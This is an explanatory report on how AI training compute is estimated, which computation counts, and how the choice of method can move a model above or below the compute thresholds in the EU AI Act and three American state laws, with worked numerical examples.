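# How training compute and evaluation scores are measured and reported near regulatory thresholds

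## Which thresholds depend on a reported number, and who reports it?

Several laws on artificial intelligence impose duties on a developer once a model passes a numerical threshold. In the European Union and three American states, that threshold is an amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Large developers also publish safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model shows a certain level of dangerous ability in tests. In both cases, the threshold takes effect only after someone records a figure, and the developer nearly always does this. The recorded value can differ from the true quantity, and near a threshold that difference can decide whether the duties or safeguards apply.

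### Compute as a count of work

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them by running data through the model repeatedly. Each pass consists of additions and multiplications on numbers in floating-point format, a computer version of scientific notation. One such operation is one FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP, while FLOP per second measures speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take some 53,000 of these chips a week, and 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as many. Chips in a real training run fall short of their rated speed, which is one reason developers have to estimate the total and cannot calculate it from a list of their equipment alone.

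Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Compute stands in for ability because of scaling laws: as training compute rises, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add that developers can easily calculate compute and forecast it before training starts, that outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle check it, and that it rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. The European Commission's reason is that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily.

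Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, as both the Commission and Heim and Koessler concede. Some models with high compute pose little danger, and some with low compute may pose a lot. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. In a 2024 critique, Hooker questions the use of compute as a proxy and warns that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

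That is a reasonable defence of the filter, but a weaker one of the measurement. Although Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to count compute, they don't consider the details critical because the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. They are right for the industry as a whole, where a factor of two amounts to six months' growth. But when a single model comes out at 9 or 11 × 10^24 FLOP depending on the method, the choice of method determines whether it crosses the 10^25 threshold.

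### The lines in the law

Only one of the three European figures is in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) counts as having "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. This total includes activities such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The other two figures come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. The Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for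 high-risk systems and, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" almost word for word the same way, as a broadly trained, adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The web copy of the Illinois act has lost a superscript and gives the threshold as "1026" operations, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*,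 a law firm's summary, confirms that 10^26 was intended.

| Line | Wording | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | "Greater than" 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Applies since August 2025; indicative criterion |
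| EU, systemic risk | "Greater than" 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025; rebuttable presumption |
| EU, downstream modifier | "Greater than a third" of the original model's training compute | The modifier becomes a provider, with duties for its modification; systemic-risk duties as well if the original model had them | Applies since August 2025; indicative criterion |
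| California | "Greater than" 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release, incident reports; with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | "Greater than" 10^26 operations | Much as in California; large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
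| Illinois | "Greater than" 10^26 operations | Much as in California; large developers also need a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The California date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the New York date from the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois dates from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*.

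The 10^26 threshold predates all of these state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the federal government, report how they protected the models' weights, and share the results of red-teaming (tests in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

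All six thresholds are worded as "greater than". The Californian and New York laws also use "at least" when they define a frontier *developer* as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power as would make a model a frontier model. This doesn't change the threshold, because a frontier model still takes more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold for new models at "greater than" 10^26 operations but its threshold for fine-tuned models at "equal to or greater than" 3 × 10^25, according to a California State Assembly paper on the bill.

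Whether a threshold must be exceeded or only reached makes no difference for a true count, because no training run stops at exactly 10^25 operations. It can matter for recorded values, because people round them. An annex to the Commission's guidelines calculates the compute of an image model from 200,000 chip-hours, an assumed chip speed and an assumed rate of use, and gives the answer as 10^23 FLOP. Those inputs multiply out to 1.08 × 10^23, so the model exceeds the 10^23 threshold only if the unrounded figure is used.

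Whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider depends on two recorded values, the compute used to train the original model and the compute used to modify it. If the original developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that retrains the model becomes a provider if it uses more than 2 × 10^25. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the European Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. In this example, not knowing the original figure lowers the modifier's threshold sixfold. A modifier close to the threshold would benefit from a low figure for its own compute and a high one for the original model's.

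The importance of a reported value also depends on what else the authorities may consider. The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules for general-purpose models even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold may fall inside them. At 10^25 FLOP, a provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the provider bears the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as equivalent capabilities or impact. The state definitions do not allow this flexibility, because a model's status under them depends on the operation count.

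### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The developer generally names a danger, such as a model giving an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, and describes how much help would be too much. It then picks relevant tests and decides which results would mean that the model has reached the threshold. The three state laws require large developers to publish these frameworks (Illinois from 2028) and to describe in them how they define and assess the thresholds. Although the legislature sets the compute threshold, the developer sets the capability thresholds and usually runs the tests.

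Compute thresholds and capability thresholds also fail in different ways. Compute is an input to training, and the number of operations is a matter of fact, so a wrong total means that somebody miscounted, misjudged or left something out. Capability is a property of the trained model that shows only in tests, and the results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. A model may score low because it cannot do the task, or because it had one attempt and no tools. Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators worry about, but they are much harder to carry out well, so Heim and Koessler would use compute to select models and evaluations to decide which safeguards those models need.

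Test scores can also matter under the compute rules. A European provider that contests the presumption at 10^25 should submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, so a low score helps it avoid the duties.

### Who writes the figure down

No public authority measures training compute directly. In the EU, the provider estimates its cumulative training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate crosses 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission and reports the figure and how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps monitoring its own usage and reports nothing. The Commission can request information, and it can designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. Ordinarily, though, it doesn't receive figures just below the threshold, where a wrong figure would benefit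 the provider most.

The three American state laws do not list training compute among the required contents of a transparency report, which include release date, languages and intended uses. If a developer estimates that it trained its model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it concludes that the model is not a frontier model, and no provision on these reports requires it to show the calculation. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

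This account of developers' incentives is inference, not a finding. Near a legal threshold, a low compute figure saves money and time and reduces exposure to penalties. A low figure helps even above 10^25 FLOP, because the European Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold when it weighs a provider's objections. Low evaluation scores are likewise convenient near a capability threshold. Marketing creates the opposite incentive, since large training runs and high benchmark scores impress customers and investors. The strength of these incentives varies by developer. A developer at 5 × 10^26 FLOP gains nothing under any of these laws by lowering its total by a fifth, and one that already has duties for an earlier model may have systems in place that make compliance inexpensive when another model crosses the threshold.

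### Training less, measuring badly, choosing the lower number

Three developers could each record 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, for different reasons, and a reader couldn't tell which reason applied from the figure alone. Developer A planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but cut its training data by a quarter. Developer B used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP but underestimated its chips' utilization, and could as easily have overestimated it. Developer C also used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but it estimated the total by two defensible methods, got 1.1 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^24, and recorded the lower result.

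A has changed its behaviour. Whether that is a loss or exactly the law's purpose, its model really is smaller by the measure the law uses, and the record is true. Heim and Koessler describe compute thresholds as hard to circumvent because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable, and so less risky, model. That argument applies to A but not to C, whose model keeps all its ability while only the number shrinks. They also list another useful feature of compute, that outsiders can verify it, but this helps against C only if outsiders actually check.

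B and C both have a false record, and the difference between them is that between random error and bias. A recorded value can be written as

recorded value = true value + bias + random error,

where the random error averages out to zero over many measurements and the bias does not. Random error makes some models near a line look too small and others too large. Bias pushes them all the same way, and in doing so moves the line. If every developer's figure came out 20 percent too low, a model would need a true total above 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP before its recorded value passed 10^25.

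Bias in this sense can arise without any intent to mislead. For example, a logging system that never records one category of computation gives totals that are too low every year. Bias can also arise when every estimate is honest. Suppose a developer makes two independent estimates, each correct on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 15 percent. If the developer always records the lower one, the recorded figure will be about 8.5 percent too low on average. Choosing the lowest of three such estimates makes it nearly 13 percent too low. An inspector who sees only the chosen estimate cannot find this bias, because each estimate would pass inspection on its own and the bias comes from the choice between them.

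## How is training compute estimated, and how far apart can honest estimates be?

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. They can work out how many operations the model's design requires for each piece of training data, or they can start from the number of chips they used, how long they ran them and how fast the chips worked. The European Commission accepts both methods. With perfect information, they give the same total. In practice, a developer has to decide what to count and sometimes guess, and several of these decisions can each move the estimate across a legal threshold.

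### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model multiplies the values that represent a token by a grid of parameters. For every token, the computer multiplies each parameter by one value and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or about 2P operations per token for a model with P parameters. This is called the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token.

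In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the model so that its prediction improves. It does two calculations for every layer. One gives the effect of the layer's parameters on the error, which the training program needs in order to correct them. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the computer needs before it can move back to the previous layer. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter. Together the two passes cost six, and the total for a training run is

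C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes during training.

A hypothetical model uses 60 billion parameters for each token and trains on 22 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) = 7.92 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth below the European threshold of 10^25.

The developer chooses both inputs, so it can do this calculation before training starts. Outsiders often know neither input. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that developers may treat a model's design and the size of its dataset as trade secrets.

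D is the number of tokens processed in training, which can be far larger than the number in the dataset. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters is trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. That comes to about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Using the size of the dataset for D would give an estimate 164 times too low.

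The factor of six also applies only if training changes every parameter. A developer that adds image recognition to an existing language model may freeze some of the model's parameters, leaving them unchanged. Training then skips one of the two backward calculations for those parameters, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per frozen parameter instead of six.

### Counting the chips

The other method multiplies four quantities:

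C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved. Suppose the developer of the example model used 8,192 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 28.3 days (2,445,120 seconds), each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilisation. Multiplying these values again gives 7.92 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission tells developers to use a weighted average of peak speeds if they mix chip types, and to calculate each period separately and add the results if the number of chips changes during training.

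A developer can read N and L from its logs, and a cloud company that rents out the chips knows them too. H is on the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation is harder to establish because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish, and how long they wait depends on the model and the skill of the engineers. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 percent. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a large public database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent for large training runs.

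The compute estimate is proportional to utilisation. With the same chips and the same 28.3 days, the estimate for the example model is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 35 percent utilisation and 9.9 × 10^24 at 50 percent. Across the range from 20 to 60 percent, it runs from 4.0 × 10^24 to 1.19 × 10^25. The model would cross the European threshold at about 50.5 percent.

A developer doesn't have to guess, because it can measure how many tokens its chips process per second. From this it usually calculates model FLOP utilisation:

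U = 6 × P × (D ÷ L) ÷ (N × H)

Substituting this U into the chip formula cancels N, L and H, leaving 6PD. A developer that measures utilisation this way has therefore made one estimate and written it in two forms. If it used the wrong number of parameters, both forms contain the same mistake, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

The word "utilisation" can also mislead. The European Commission defines U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". Common monitoring software uses nearly the same term for the share of time a chip is running any program. A chip can be busy 95 percent of the time while working at 40 percent of its peak speed. An employee who used the software's 95 percent as U would record 1.88 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model.

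The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the chip method without a utilisation term, as chip-days multiplied by peak speed. For the example model this gives 1.98 × 10^25, about twice the European threshold. The Forum suggests firms may use this calculation for a first screening, which is sensible because no run can exceed what its chips could do at full speed. A model below the threshold on this calculation therefore needs no closer look. As a final figure for the example model, the result would be two and a half times too high.

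Specialists disagree about which method is better. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, since the chip method usually means assuming a utilisation rate. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (2023), in *Please Report Your Compute*, also consider counting operations more accurate in general, but find the chip method easier for complicated designs. Erben and colleagues recommend the chip method to regulators because it is simple, covers any training technique and does not require developers to reveal a model's design. Much of this disagreement depends on who is estimating, because the usual objection to the chip method is that it requires guessing U, which a developer with good logs does not have to do.

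### Which parameters, and how long a text?

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called the active parameters. Suppose the example model is a mixture of experts with 480 billion parameters, of which 60 billion are active. Using the total in the formula would give 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the right answer.

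The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers 6PD only for "some dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, it gives the more general rule of multiplying the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Erben et al. and Epoch AI both count only active parameters. Using the total for a mixture-of-experts model is therefore a mistake. It also overstates compute, so a developer near a threshold has a strong reason to notice it.

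Even active parameters don't all require the same amount of computation. A model looks up each incoming token in a table of parameters, and Epoch AI counts this lookup as zero operations. In the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, these tables held about 62 million of the 213 million parameters. Their share is small in very large models, and the Frontier Model Forum lets developers ignore such details as long as all their approximations together change the compute total by less than 5 percent.

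The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier tokens in the same text. The comparison itself involves no parameters, so a count per parameter misses it, and the work grows with the length of the text. In a standard transformer, attention adds roughly

text length ÷ (12 × model width)

to the cost of each token, where the width is the number of values that represent one token inside the model.

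For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with a width of 16,384, training on texts of about 8,000 tokens takes 4 percent more compute than the simple formula gives, and training on texts of about 131,000 tokens takes 67 percent more. According to Erben and colleagues, only about 5 percent of the model's training involved the very long texts, so the average addition is about 7 percent. This matches their own comparison, in which the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. They call the difference small and recommend the simple formula for most purposes, but advise a more detailed one for models that train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The difference is still larger than the Frontier Model Forum's 5 percent allowance.

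The European Commission's test for when a provider may leave attention out of a compute estimate appears to contain a mistake. A footnote requires the number of *parameters* to be significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. For texts of 131,000 tokens, that means significantly more than 11,000 parameters, and every modern language model has far more. The condition makes sense if it refers to the model's width. Llama 3.1 405B easily passes the test as written, even for the texts on which attention adds two thirds to the compute. A provider that follows the footnote literally can leave attention out of any estimate.

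### Which peak speed?

Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and they calculate faster with shorter numbers. The H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers. Its peak for 8-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count each operation once, whatever the number format, so the format does not affect 6PD. But in the chip formula, H must be the peak speed for the format the developer used.

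If the example model's chips had worked in 8-bit format throughout, at 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, they would have performed 1.58 × 10^25 operations in the same 28.3 days. A developer that entered the 16-bit speed out of habit would record half that number and conclude that its model was below the European threshold. Some training runs mix formats, and jobs in different formats sometimes share a chip. For shared chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, although they acknowledge that the result may be too high.

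Developers often don't report the number format they used, so Epoch AI assumes the most likely one. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, OpenAI disclosed that training one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, but did not specify the format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50 percent utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single V100 for a week, Epoch AI estimates that the unreported format and chip settings could change the result fourfold.

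Nvidia's datasheets also quote a higher speed for calculations in which half the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern, because the chip can skip the zeros. On the H100, this "sparse" speed is double the ordinary "dense" one. Most training doesn't use the pattern, so a developer that copies the sparse speed doubles its estimate. The sparse speed for 16-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as the dense speed for 8-bit numbers, so a reader who finds "1,979" in a compute calculation can't tell from the number alone whether it is right.

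Estimates can differ by a further factor of two depending on how an operation is defined. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. Manufacturers count this as two operations when stating a chip's speed, as does Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, but some profilers (software that measures a program's activity) count it as one. A developer using such a profiler would record 3.96 × 10^24 operations for the example model. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu found in their own use that profilers sometimes overcount and sometimes undercount.

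BitNet, an experimental design that uses an extremely short number format, stores most parameters as single bits and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six for such a model could fall as low as 0.16, which would reduce the example model to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. They derive this from the energy each operation consumes, which is about 38 times lower than in an ordinary model. But energy use doesn't measure the number of operations, and the suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own recommendation to count all operations equally. If the computer still performs one addition per parameter, the forward pass should take roughly half as many operations as before, not a thirty-eighth. No rule settles this yet, though the three American state laws count integer operations, while the EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point ones.

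### Work the computer does twice

The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them when needed. If a developer recalculates everything, the computer performs the forward pass twice, which adds two operations per parameter and token. The total rises by one third, from 6PD to 8PD. For the example model, that is an increase from 7.92 × 10^24 to 1.056 × 10^25 FLOP, so the repeated work alone would put it over the European threshold.

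The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving these operations out because they save memory and do not make the model more capable. The European Commission says providers "need not" include them. The definition of a frontier model in the three state laws has no such exception.

The choice of whether to count recalculated operations is easy to miss in the chip method, where it depends on which version of utilisation a developer uses. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the 6PD operations that training requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including recalculation. With full recalculation, a run with 40 percent model utilisation has 53 percent hardware utilisation. A developer that takes operation counts directly from its chips gets the higher total unless it subtracts the repeated work, which it can do accurately only if it knows how much its software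 recalculated.

Failures make much less difference. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something breaks about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues. Failures occurred about every three hours during the training of Llama 3 and reduced utilisation by an estimated 1 percent.

### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both calculations. The two sets of estimates were closely correlated (R² = 0.897, where 1 would be a perfect fit), but they differed by a factor of 1.4, give or take 0.68. They also cite earlier work by Epoch AI in which the methods usually agreed and differed by a factor of two at most, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs.

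Two methods that differ by a factor of 1.4 agree poorly near a threshold, because the gap is wider than the 30 percent error margin the Commission allows. The 23 models are also a favourable sample, because their developers published the details. But a developer using its own logs should estimate compute more accurately than researchers using published papers.

To reduce the problem, Erben and colleagues suggest making both estimates and combining them, but their study gives two different rules for doing so. The main text uses the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. The annex with the proposed guidance uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower unless the estimates are equal. If the methods give 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, a ratio of 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24. The model therefore exceeds the European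 threshold of 10^25 only under the main text's rule. The Commission adopted neither rule and leaves the choice of method to the provider.

### Estimates from outside

For most leading models of 2025 and 2026, outsiders don't know the number of parameters and training tokens, or which chips were used and for how long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, still tries to estimate their compute from whatever evidence it can find.

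One approach estimates compute from test scores. Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose training compute it knows and, for each test, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. It checks how well the curves predict by leaving out some of the scores and repeating the calculation. According to its notes on models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

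The weakness of this approach is that a developer with better training methods gets higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI tries to compare only models of similar efficiency, but it may not know how efficient a secret training method is. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new techniques for training models to reason let developers cut the compute of the initial training run roughly tenfold without losing performance. If that rough estimate is about right, a curve fitted to older models could overestimate a newer model's compute by a factor of ten.

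Other estimates start from training costs or evidence about data centres. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI ran between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26, so the whole range is above the American threshold of 10^26. At 30 percent utilisation, the low ends give 9.2 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

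| Model | Epoch AI's low estimate (FLOP) | High estimate (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | 10 |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^26 | 100 |

For the three OpenAI models, the low and high figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so Epoch AI sees a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside the range. The European threshold is the low end of the range for GPT-4o and the high end for GPT-4o mini. Claude Opus 4 could be above or below the American threshold.

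Across the database as a whole, Epoch AI uses broader labels, each with a 90 percent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of 31. A model gets the label of its least certain entry among compute, parameters and dataset size, so its compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests. The interval for a "confident" estimate of 7.92 × 10^24 would run from 2.6 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI classes GPT-4 as "speculative" because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run.

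Training compute is no easier to estimate for newer models. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate relies largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as "often vague". Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so other developers have probably used more than Grok 4 did without disclosing enough for anyone to show it.

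Outsiders can sometimes rank models by training compute even when the exact figures are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. Outside estimates can also identify a model far above a threshold, as Grok 4 is in Europe, but they can't show which side of a threshold a model is on when it is close.

### The choices in order of size

The table applies each choice separately to the example model, whose total under the usual conventions is 7.92 × 10^24 FLOP.

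| Choice | Factor | Recorded value (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters instead of active ones | 8 (depends on the model) | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Peak speed without utilisation | 2.5 | 1.98 × 10^25 |
| Sparse peak speed instead of dense | 2 | 1.58 × 10^25 |
| Peak speed for 8-bit numbers when the run used 16-bit | 2 | 1.58 × 10^25 |
| Multiplication and addition counted as one operation | 0.5 | 3.96 × 10^24 |
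| Utilisation assumed at 35 or 50 percent | 1.4 between the two | 6.9 or 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Full recalculation included | 1.33 | 1.056 × 10^25 |
| Attention included, with Llama 3.1's mix of text lengths | 1.07 | 8.5 × 10^24 |

Differences of a factor of two or more are mostly mistakes that a careful engineer with access to the records would catch. A developer that measures utilisation no longer has to guess it. Estimates can still differ over recalculation and attention even with perfect records, because the computer performs those operations and the developer has to decide whether to count them. Leaving out both gives 7.92 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model, and including both gives 1.13 × 10^25. The European Commission's guidelines allow either figure.

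## Which computation counts towards the total?

A developer that has estimated the compute of its main training run still has to decide what other computation to count. Large models usually go through further training after that run, often on text that other models generated or scored, and their developers try many ideas that never reach the final product. In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), the AI developer Cohere complained that it was unclear how to calculate the total and warned that developers might game the thresholds. The European Commission, an industry association and two groups of researchers have proposed counting rules, and the same model can fall above or below the European threshold depending on whose rules its developer follows.

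### A ledger for the example model

The 7.92 × 10^24 FLOP calculated for the example model covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose its developer then used another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

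Some of the pre-training text was synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model. The developer generated it with a larger model that it had trained earlier using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating the text took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer kept only the best tenth. Training a smaller model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher) is called distillation. The developer also recalculated intermediate results during pre-training to save memory, which added 2.64 × 10^24 FLOP.

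| Work | Compute (× 10^24 FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.92 | 7.92 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 9.12 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data, kept | 0.15 | 9.27 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data, discarded | 1.35 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Recalculation | 2.64 | 1.33 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 30 | 4.33 × 10^25 |

The total passes 10^25 when the developer adds the discarded text, which the example model never saw.

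### Four sets of rules

The European Commission starts from an explanatory passage in the AI Act that includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. It generally wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief, is narrower and excludes compute used for work whose results are not explicitly in the final model.

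In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the widest count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They want developers to include all computation used to develop the finished system, apart from openly available resources and work that only reduces risks to society.

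| Work | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, though not named | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data, kept | Counts unless publicly accessible | No rule | Counts | Does not count if other models could reuse it |
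| Synthetic data, discarded | Counts unless publicly accessible | No rule | Counts | Does not count if other models could reuse it |
| Training a teacher | Need not count | No rule | Counts unless the teacher is openly available | Does not count, but running it during distillation does |
| Training a reward model | Need not count | No rule | Counts under the general rule | Does not count unless the two models train each other |
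| Merged models | Compute behind all the combined weights counts | All of it counts if the developer then trains them together | Counts under the general rule, except open models | Sum or largest model, depending on the technique |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Discarded branches do not count | Discarded branches count; basic research is a grey area | Do not count |
| Safety work | Tests need not count; training does | No rule | Does not count if it only reduces risk | No exemption for safety training |
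| Recalculation | Need not count | Does not count | Counts | Left out by both recommended formulas |

The example model's total is 4.33 × 10^25 FLOP under the principles of Casper and colleagues and 1.06 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules. It is 9.12 × 10^24 under the rules of Erben and colleagues, because they treat reusable synthetic data like any other dataset. A developer that follows the Forum gets 9.12 × 10^24 if it excludes synthetic data and 1.06 × 10^25 if it counts that data.

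Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the authority asks about them. Reinforcement learning makes up 13 percent of the example model's 9.12 × 10^24, so the developer could leave it out and record 7.92 × 10^24. With this allowance, a model with a true total of almost 1.25 × 10^25 could stay under the threshold. A difference of a fifth matters for a model this close to the threshold, although Erben and colleagues argue that it hardly matters because compute thresholds distinguish orders of magnitude.

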